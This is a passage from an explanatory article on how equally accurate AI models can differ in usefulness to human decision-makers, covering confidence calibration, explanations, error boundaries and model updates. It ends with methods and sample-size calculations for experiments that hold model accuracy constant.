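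A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the low-alignment group's, but the researchers had used multicalibration to adjust the AI's estimates, based on games played by 302 other participants. The adjustment reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12. People's final guesses matched the more common colour only about two percentage points more often than in the low-alignment group, whether their first guess had been good or bad, and the evidence was strong only for rounds that began with a good guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer adjustments or more data. The 15-point difference came from giving people different evidence, so two points is the best current estimate of what a developer could gain in this game by realigning the AI's confidence.

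### Identical answers with different explanations

Explanations can also vary while a model's answers stay the same, as in Bansal, Wu and colleagues' experiments on complementarity. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the same answers and confidence scores for a given task, but some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's answer for reviews, and short written arguments for logic questions.

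On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answers and confidence, and 88% when explanations were added. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

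They also tested explanations meant to make people doubt the AI at the right times. When the AI's confidence was low, one version also gave the case for its second most likely answer. People agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their decisions didn't significantly improve, because people who doubt an answer still have to find a better one. Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve decisions either, but on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-written version of these adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. As with human-like and reverse aids, people's opinions didn't reliably show which version helped them more.

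Revealing how a model works can even make its mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two or all eight features of each apartment, and people saw either its full calculation or only its prediction. After rounding, all four versions gave identical predictions for each apartment in the study.

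People who saw how the two-feature model calculated prices were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the calculation were less likely to correct these errors.

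Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartments themselves, and two of their later experiments support this. When people estimated the price before seeing the model, those who saw its calculation corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared. A buyer choosing between an explained and an unexplained version of the same model should therefore ask whether people will look at the case before the explanation.

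### Language models' confidence

Chatbots built on language models can express confidence as a percentage, in words or by marking doubtful parts of an answer. If equally accurate models differ in discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, buyers have a practical reason to compare it. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older open models, such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, and found that accuracy and discrimination were strongly correlated (0.84) on a reading comprehension test. This implies that discrimination still varied among equally accurate models, about half as much as it did across all the models. The confidence scores came from the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible answer, which chatbot users usually don't see.

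The information users see can change how they feel without changing how well they decide. In a study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice. Some saw an explanation of its uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict, and some no explanation. All three groups rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.7 or 5.8 on a seven-point scale. People were significantly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, though only by 0.2 to 0.4 points. This could help if the AI is right more often when it is certain, but would do harm if the AI is overconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in other languages as well as in English.

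The level of detail at which uncertainty is shown also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people saw a language model's uncertainty about individual words or word fragments, about the relationships described in the answer, or about the answer as a whole. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. The other two displays made people less confident in their final answers. When the marks were on relationships, people also clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches to check the answer. They reported relying more on the AI, although they agreed with it no more often. Some apparently used the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking.

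## Does it help if people can learn when a model is wrong?

A confidence score applies to one answer at a time, but the doctor can also learn which kinds of X-ray a model tends to get wrong, either from experience or from someone who has tested it. Researchers call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. If she knows where that line is, she can overrule the model when it is likely to be wrong, even if its confidence score is high.

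Suppose models E and F each diagnose 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, and 40 of the 100 come from a portable machine at the patient's bedside. Model E is right on all 60 ordinary X-rays but only 20 of the portable ones. Model F is right on 80% of each kind. A doctor working alone is right on 70% of each kind. Once she learns that model E is often wrong on portable X-rays, she can follow it on the ordinary ones and diagnose the portable ones herself, which gives her 60 + 28 = 88 right answers. Model F has no such weakness to learn, so her best strategy is to follow it every time, which gives her 80.

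### Simple and consistent boundaries

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used a game to test whether people can learn an error boundary. Online workers watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, while an AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each one as defective. The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. To score well, they had to work out when Marvin made mistakes, using the result they saw after each object.

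Workers scored higher when the boundary was simple. For example, they did better when Marvin was wrong only about red squares than when it was wrong about both red squares and small circles. Scores also fell as the number of visible features rose, because there were more possible patterns. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance.

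Even a simple pattern took time to learn. One worker's Marvin was always wrong about small circles. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She worked out that colour was irrelevant after about 45 objects, and made few mistakes after that.

The researchers also made the boundary less consistent. In two versions, Marvin was wrong about most of the objects that fitted the pattern (85% in one version and 70% in the other) and never wrong about the others. In both, the share of workers who made the right choice rose steadily as they played. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and this share stayed close to half.

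Part of the damage has nothing to do with learning. Suppose every version of Marvin is right 80% of the time, the level at which someone who always accepts its answers would break even. The table shows what a worker who already knew the pattern could earn:

| Wrong on objects that fit the pattern | Wrong on other objects | Share of objects that fit | Best average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|---|
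| 100% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 cents |
| 85% | 0% | 24% | 3.1 cents |
| 70% | 0% | 29% | 2.9 cents |
| 85% | 15% | 7% | 0.9 cents |

When mistakes occur on both sides of the boundary, the pattern is harder to learn, and even knowing it perfectly is worth less than a third as much as when the boundary is consistent.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn. Workers who overruled the model could also get the right answer by pressing a button, whereas a doctor has to work it out herself. The 88 right answers with model E therefore depend on her being better than the model at reading portable X-rays.

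### When the model changes

Someone who has learned a model's error boundary can misjudge when to trust its replacement. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, called an update compatible if what users have learned from experience still holds. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They found that a more accurate but incompatible update can make the human-AI team perform worse.

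Suppose the doctor has learned to trust model E only on ordinary X-rays, and her hospital then installs an update that is right on 85% of each kind. If she keeps her old habit, she gets 51 ordinary X-rays and 28 portable ones right. Her score falls from 88 to 79, although the model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%. If she learned to follow the new model every time, she would get 85 right, still fewer than before. An update that was right on all 60 ordinary X-rays and 25 portable ones would also be 85% accurate, but she could keep her habit and her score of 88.

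The two updates are equally accurate, and their difference in compatibility matters only to someone who has used model E. A new doctor might still prefer the second update because its boundary is easier to learn.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty during retraining for mistakes that the old model did not make, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

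### Telling people where a model fails

Learning by trial and error is slow, and in a hospital the errors can harm patients. Developers often know about a weakness they can't easily fix, because the fix needs expensive new data or causes failures elsewhere, but they could tell users about it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people, each of whom checked hotel reviews for fakes, labelled satellite images or identified birds.

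For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses. The researchers told the second and third groups that the AI was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only three of ten cases from two categories where it often erred, such as very short reviews or similar-looking woodpeckers. On those ten cases, the third group also saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

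People given the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than unaided people on reviews and eight points more accurate on birds. The AI's answers alone did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. But people given the descriptions weren't significantly more accurate than people given only the answers, which weakens the evidence for the descriptions. On satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time, neither kind of help made a significant difference. Complementarity occurred only for birds.

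The descriptions did not always work as the researchers expected. They helped people correct the AI on woodpeckers, where people who saw only its answers did worse than those with no help. On fake reviews, people improved only on the cases without warnings, where they relied on the AI more, perhaps because they took the lack of a warning to mean it was reliable.

People could have used the warnings on reviews much better. If there are only two possible answers and a model is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its recommendation is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer on every review with a warning and following it on the rest would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. People who saw the warnings got about 70% right, slightly below the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

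The researchers also told both groups with AI help that the AI was 90% accurate, when its actual accuracy was 73%. Since both heard the same figure, the comparison between them is fair, but the descriptions may have helped partly by correcting participants' inflated idea of the AI's accuracy.

Later work teaches people about a model's failures before they start using it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain a disappointing 2023 result by Mozannar and colleagues, who had used software to find and describe a model's weak spots and then taught them to users. Team accuracy improved when people classified images, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

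Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam-question study with 20 people, but asked them only to say whether they would use the AI for each question, instead of answering it. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (p = .0009). The two results are compatible because a person may know that a model is likely to be wrong and still have no better answer of her own.

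The lessons also made some predictions worse. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions where they didn't really fit. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, and participants saw the same questions before and after it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

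Some models may have few weaknesses worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues took a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. A lower threshold would have included more skills, but as models improve, an increasing share of their mistakes may be scattered among cases they usually get right. A doctor would find such mistakes, like model F's, hard to anticipate.

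In a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making, only six let participants learn whether their decisions had been right, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). The same paper reports that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability. Most experiments may therefore understate the value of a model with an easily learned error boundary, because their participants have no chance to learn it.

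### Mistakes on easy cases

Many people start out expecting a model to struggle with whatever they find hard themselves, so a mistake on an easy case goes against their expectations. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested whether such mistakes especially harm a model's reputation.

In one experiment, people read 30 sentences from descriptions of laptops or jackets, each with a label that a simulated classifier had supposedly assigned. Ten sentences were easy to classify, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood. Ten were difficult, and ten were nearly impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Three versions of the classifier each made eight mistakes, so all were 73% accurate. One version made its mistakes on the easy sentences, another on the difficult ones, and the third on the nearly impossible ones. Forty-five people saw each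 version, judged whether each label was right, and then estimated how many labels were right overall.

The study reports how often people agreed with the labels on each kind of sentence. Since a sentence could describe only a laptop or a jacket, those rates also limit how often people's own judgements could have been right:

| Where the mistakes fell | Perceived accuracy | Labels people agreed with | Estimated accuracy of people's judgements |
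|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 64% | 90% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | At most 80% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 86% | At most 81% |

People thought the classifier with easy mistakes was the least accurate, but they made the best decisions with it. They caught nearly all of its mistakes, and it was always right on the hardest sentences, where they had little idea of the answer and tended to accept its label. The performance of an earlier group that classified the sentences without labels suggests that people alone would have got about 75% right. The classifier with easy mistakes therefore appears to have achieved complementarity, although Papenmeier and colleagues were studying perceptions and did not make this comparison.

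The perceived accuracies also suggest that people didn't judge the classifier that made easy mistakes too harshly. Their estimates of its accuracy were close to the share of its labels they had agreed with. The other two classifiers seemed more accurate because many of their mistakes went unnoticed.

A poor reputation could still do harm if it discouraged people from using a good tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this in an experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

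More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (an average of $0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25, p = .161), though Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to lower bids more. In exploratory analyses, easy errors did lower the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least when there were five errors. People's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them also fell more after easy errors (p = .036).

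Two features of the bids limit what this null result shows. First, people responded only weakly even to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. That 20-cent difference is more than three times the one in the experiment, though success also depended on how well people wrote their own instructions. Second, the main comparison used average bids. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid less for those and more for hard ones, which might leave their average unchanged.

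To explain their result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment (how well a tool's pattern of errors fits what people expect) from clarity (how sure people are about what the tool can do). For example, people know what a calculator is good for even though it is nothing like a person. In the experiment, people expected errors on simple diagrams less than errors on complex ones, but both patterns were about equally easy to notice. If people care mainly about clarity, that would explain why their bids were similar.

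The assembly-line game fits this idea, because red squares are no harder for a person than blue ones, yet people learned to expect mistakes on them. The idea would also help explain why people found aids with human-like mistakes more predictable than reverse aids, whose mistakes on easy cases followed no visible pattern. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that varies both how expected the errors are and how noticeable their pattern is. They predict that a hard-to-notice pattern would reduce use more than an unexpected one. Until someone runs the experiment, the evidence that a clear pattern matters comes from comparing very different studies.

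### Guessing from a few answers

A general-purpose chatbot can attempt so many tasks that no user will test it on all of them. People see a few answers and guess how well it will do on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make this guess the human generalisation function.

They give an example in which a more capable model can be worse for its user. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first model concludes that it can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem assumes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable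 calculus, it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The second model is worse for her only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. But a model that could do arithmetic and single-variable calculus would be just as accurate on these 30 questions, and its limit would be where most people expect it.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answers. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. The 18,972 judgements they collected covered 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would change it, and used its predictions to score eight chatbots on how well each chatbot's performance matched people's expectations.

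GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who would insist on 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the scores for the stricter users ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, which corresponds to a difference of one or two percentage points in how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong. The study also predicted what people would believe after seeing a single example, nobody relied on the models, and all eight are now several generations old.

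People seem to judge other people better than they judge AI. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an account of the same project, reports that participants were good at predicting whether a person who got one question right would also get a related one right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. Similarly, in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf were closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

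*Human Learning about AI* (2024) shows that such guesses can affect whether people use a tool. In laboratory experiments, people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, which distorted their beliefs and sometimes led to poor choices about adopting it. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, potential users saw unhelpful answers, some closer than others to what a person would expect. The less similar answers were no more informative about the chatbot's quality, but they significantly reduced trust and later use. This conflicts with the null result for diagrams, perhaps because an odd answer about a child is more alarming than a badly drawn flow chart, or because the parents did not see a series of ten examples from which they could learn a pattern.

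Experience alone may not correct these assumptions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. Participants also never fully learned the strengths and weaknesses of the AI they worked with. People in the assembly-line game did learn the boundary when it involved two visible features and they got feedback on every object. But a chatbot's boundary can span dozens of subjects, and its users often never find out which answers were wrong.

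## How can an experiment hold accuracy constant?

All these comparisons depend on the models being equally accurate. If one were even slightly more accurate, its users might make better decisions for that reason alone. Experimenters can prevent this by writing an artificial adviser's answers themselves, moving a real model's threshold, picking equally accurate models from a large collection, changing only what a model displays, or changing only what its users know.

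### Changing correct answers

An artificial adviser gives the experimenter the most control. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' age task, in which people judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, shows how to build one that is 76% accurate:

1. Collect 50 photographs with known answers.
2. Ask about 100 people to judge all 50 without help, and rank the photographs by how many people got each one right.
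3. Copy the list of correct answers and change 12 of them. An adviser that gives these answers is right about 38 of the 50 photographs, or 76%.
4. Choose which 12 to change according to the property under test, such as the hardest photographs for human-like mistakes or the easiest for reverse mistakes.
5. Split the photographs into two sets of 25 with six changed answers in each, so that the adviser is 76% accurate in both the practice round and the scored round.

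In this task, the majority's answer was wrong for exactly 12 photographs, so the human-like adviser repeated the majority's answers. The same method can produce almost any other pattern of mistakes, and it also works for simulated assistants that favour false alarms or misses.

The main drawback is that trained models may never make such mistakes. An artificial adviser also has no confidence scores or reasons of its own, so the experimenter has to leave them out or invent them. If there are more than two possible answers, the experimenter must decide which wrong answer to give, and an absurd one is easier to catch than a plausible one.

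An experiment that holds accuracy constant can easily vary two other things at once. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose which answers to change based only on how many people had judged each photograph correctly. If the 12 hardest photographs mostly showed teenagers who looked older, the human-like adviser would mostly err by saying "over 21", while the reverse adviser might not. Any difference in people's decisions could then come from the kind of mistake instead of how much the adviser's errors overlap with people's. An experimenter could avoid this by changing six answers about people over 21 and six about people under 21 in each version.

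### Moving a threshold

Many real models calculate a score for each case and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Accuracy usually peaks at a middle threshold and falls on either side. An experimenter can therefore run the model on cases with known answers, calculate its accuracy at every threshold, and choose one threshold below the peak and one above it that give the same accuracy.

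Suppose half of 100 X-rays show pneumonia. One of the earlier 80%-accurate models had 2 misses and 18 false alarms, and the other had 18 misses and 2 false alarms. They could be a single model used at two thresholds. It would flag 66 X-rays as pneumonia at the low threshold and 34 at the high one. Only the low-threshold version flags the 32 X-rays whose scores fall between the thresholds, and the two versions agree on the rest. They are equally accurate because exactly half of those 32 X-rays show pneumonia.

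This method takes little work and uses a real model's mistakes. But it varies only the balance between false alarms and misses, and the two versions stop being equally accurate if pneumonia becomes more or less common. Both are also less accurate than the model could be, so a hospital that considered false alarms and misses equally bad would use neither. If the scores of healthy and diseased lungs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two versions' thresholds would get about 85 of the 100 X-rays right.

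### Choosing among near-equal models

Experimenters who want complete, realistic models can train many and pick some with the same test score. This often works because the same data usually support many good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, according to *Rashomon Capacity* (2022).

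Some of this variety comes from developers' choices, such as which features to use and what kind of model to train. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that variety can remain even when developers fix all these choices, because training involves chance and the data may be noisy or lack the information needed to single out one model.

Noise in the outcomes seems especially important for finding equally accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that when outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample. Developers then have to use simpler models to avoid fitting the noise, and a larger share of those models look about equally good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that researchers have proved the link between noise and near-equal models in specific cases. Equally accurate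 models should therefore be easy to find for noisy tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and harder for tasks with little noise.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many models from different starting points, samples of the data or sets of features.
2. Test them all on the same held-out cases and keep those whose scores are close to the best. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set. For some simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees, software can list the whole set.
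3. Choose two models that differ as much as possible in the property under test and as little as possible in everything else.
4. Test this pair again on new cases.

The last step matters because models with different long-run accuracies can get the same score by luck. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees, for example, all got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. At that accuracy, a score on 50 cases has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so trees with long-run accuracies of 64% and 76% could both easily get 35.

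Real models also tend to differ in several ways at once. Tsuchiya and Baba's trees gave different reasons as well as different answers, so their users might have responded to either. The best available pair may also not differ much. Looking for individual cases on which the models conflict can help. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes measures of this kind for companies that sell AI systems in the European Union.

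*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that showed reviewers a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. Some applicants get a better score from one model than from the other. Among these applicants, any systematic difference in outcomes between those whose reviewers saw the better score and those whose reviewers saw the worse one must come from the score. This design can show that the choice of model changes decisions. To show that it improves them, the experimenter also needs to know which decisions were right, and admissions decisions rarely have an agreed right answer.

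### Keeping the answers the same

An experimenter can avoid having to match two models' accuracy by using only one model. The experimenter runs it once, saves its answers, and shows everyone the same answers, but randomly assigns people to see different confidence scores or explanations. Accuracy is then the same on every case. Saving the answers is important with chatbots, which may answer the same question differently the next time.

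The displays must not change what the model recommends. On a yes-or-no question, for example, 45% confidence in "yes" amounts to recommending "no". An experimenter who alters confidence scores must therefore keep each one on its original side of 50%, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did when they inflated theirs. Longer explanations take more time to read, so a fair comparison should record time as well as accuracy.

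This method is the most reliable way to match accuracy, but it can't test error overlap or the balance of false alarms and misses, because the model's mistakes are always the same.

The experimenter can instead keep both the answers and the display the same and change what people know about the model. Cabrera and colleagues showed people an AI's answers but described the AI's weaknesses to only some of them. Their principles were that a description should help people decide whether to overrule the model and what to answer instead, be short and easy to remember, and cover only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences. They also included a group with no AI, which makes it possible to measure the value of assistance too.

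What people learn should concern only the model. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's card game, it concerned the task itself.

Changing what people know compares informed and uninformed users of one model, so it doesn't directly help a doctor choose between two. To compare two models, an experimenter could vary both the model and what people know about it. In the earlier example, model E was often wrong on portable X-rays, while model F's mistakes followed no pattern. Four groups could each use one of these models, with or without a description of where it fails. If the description helped model E's users much more than model F's, the experiment would show that model E's simple error boundary makes it more useful to people who know about it.

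### Proving that two models match

On a fixed set of cases, researchers can match two models' accuracy by counting correct answers. An adviser with 12 changed answers is 76% accurate on those 50 photographs. But a hospital needs to know how accurate a model will be on future X-rays, and it can only estimate that from a sample.

A non-significant difference between two models' accuracies doesn't show that they are equally accurate, though researchers often treat it as if it does. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 X-rays right and another gets 74. Only the first model is right on 13 of the X-rays, and only the second is right on 7. The difference is not significant (p = .18), but the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 13 points for the first model to a lead of about one point for the second. With a small enough test set, the difference between almost any two models would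 be non-significant.

The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the conclusion rested on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say the mistake is still widespread across the sciences.

They and Lakens recommend an equivalence test instead. No test can prove that two models are exactly equal, but this one can show that any difference is too small to matter:

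1. Before collecting data, set a margin, which is the largest difference in accuracy that would be negligible.
2. Test both models on the same cases.
3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
4. Declare a match only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, each ruling out a large lead for one of the models. In a big sample, a difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin, in which case the models count as matched.

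There is no standard margin, so Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to justify theirs. In a matched-accuracy design, the margin should be small enough that a leftover difference in accuracy could not explain the result. Suppose people accept 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of incorrect opposing advice, as in Berger and colleagues' data. Each extra point of model accuracy would then raise team accuracy by between 0.20 and 0.34 points, so a leftover difference of three points could change team accuracy by at most about one point. A three-point margin would therefore be acceptable in an experiment designed to detect a five-point difference in team accuracy, but not in one designed to detect a one-point difference.

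### How many cases a match requires

An experimenter can score each case 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the difference in accuracy. Cases scored 0 add no variation, so the precision of the estimate depends on q, the share of cases on which exactly one model is right. If the two models are equally accurate, the variance of the scores is q.

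Lakens's formula for paired data then gives the number of cases:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × q / Δ² ≈ 8.56 × q / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin. The value 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring a match to 5%, and 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of confirming a match when the two models are exactly equal.

| Cases on which exactly one model is right | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
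|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,300 | 480 | 170 |
| 20% | 17,100 | 1,900 | 690 |
| 40% | 34,300 | 3,800 | 1,370 |

It therefore takes more cases to show that two models are equally accurate when their mistakes overlap less. Models A and B from the earlier example are both 80% accurate but never wrong on the same X-ray, so on 40% of X-rays one is right and the other is wrong. Showing that their accuracy matches to within one percentage point would take about 34,000 X-rays. It would take an eighth as many for two models that differ in this way on only 5% of X-rays, but an experiment would also have much less difference between them to detect.

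These figures are for models with exactly equal accuracy. If their true accuracies differ by half a point, a test with a one-point margin and q = 20% needs about 49,500 cases, because the true difference is closer to the margin. Only the models have to judge all these cases, and the participants can see a much smaller selection.

Testing both models on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed. With separate test sets, showing that two 80%-accurate models are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy would require about 27,400 cases per model. The function *size.equiv.prop.ps* calculates sample sizes for paired tests. According to its documentation, equivalence tests often need very large samples.

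The choice of test also matters in small samples. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) introduced a test for paired yes-or-no results and compared it with two older ones in simulations. With 30 cases and a margin of 10 points, the older tests wrongly declared equivalence up to 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, while Tango's test stayed close to 5%. Tango's test also works when two models are right and wrong on exactly the same cases in the sample. Even then, the sample would need at least 268 cases to show that the models' accuracy matches within one point, because a small sample might have missed the cases on which they differ.

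Tango also notes that two diagnostic tests should match on both sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the true negative rate). This requires separate equivalence tests for X-rays with and without pneumonia. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the X-rays in each group, the experimenter needs about 17,000 X-rays per group. Where pneumonia is rare, finding enough X-rays with it could be the hardest part of the study.

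### Showing every participant the same number of mistakes

Two models may be equally accurate over 17,000 cases, but each participant sees only a few of them. If an 80%-accurate model advises people on 20 randomly chosen cases, the accuracy they observe has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about nine percentage points. Roughly one participant in five will see the model get 14 or fewer right, and another one in five will see 18 or more right, so the same model can appear much more accurate to some participants than to others. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach in which people were more likely to take a model's advice when they had seen it perform better.

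If every participant gets a new random selection, these differences mostly average out. With 50 people per group, the average accuracy that two groups observe would typically differ by about two points. But many experiments show everyone the same 20 cases. If two models are equally accurate overall but one is right and the other wrong on 20% of cases, the difference between their scores on 20 random cases has a standard deviation of 10 points. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce this difference, because they all see the same unrepresentative selection.

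An experimenter can hold accuracy constant by fixing the number of mistakes participants see from each model. To compare two models at 80% accuracy, the experimenter picks 16 cases that the first model gets right and 4 that it gets wrong, then does the same for the second. If the experiment has practice and scored rounds, each round should have the same 20% error rate. The experimenter can then shuffle the cases within each round separately for each participant.

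Ideally, both models advise on the same 20 cases, because one model's cases might otherwise be easier for people. Suppose both models are right on 14 cases, only the first is right on 2, only the second is right on another 2, and both are wrong on 2. Each model then makes four mistakes. These numbers should also reflect how often each combination occurs in the full test set, because deliberately picking cases on which the models disagree will exaggerate the difference between them.

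Participants shouldn't know exactly how many mistakes the AI will make, especially if they learn the correct answer after each case. Someone who knows it will make four, and has already seen four, can safely accept all the remaining advice.

### Measuring overlap when accuracies differ

Sometimes matching is impossible, because a buyer has to choose between two finished products or a researcher wants to compare many existing models. It is still possible to ask whether one model's mistakes overlap more with a person's after allowing for their accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020, called error consistency:

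κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

The observed match is the share of cases on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong. The expected match is what this share would be if their errors were independent, which is hm + (1 − h)(1 − m), where h is the person's accuracy and m is the model's. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, a negative κ means that they overlap less, and a κ of 1 means that they fall on exactly the same cases.

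Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 X-rays correctly and is considering model G, which gets 80 right, and model H, which gets 90 right:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Both the doctor and the model right | 62 | 67 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 7 |
| Observed match | 74% | 74% |
| Expected match | 62% | 66% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Highest κ possible at these accuracies | 0.74 | 0.41 |

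Both models match the doctor equally often, but more of model H's matches would be expected by chance because H is more accurate. By this measure, H's mistakes are less like the doctor's.

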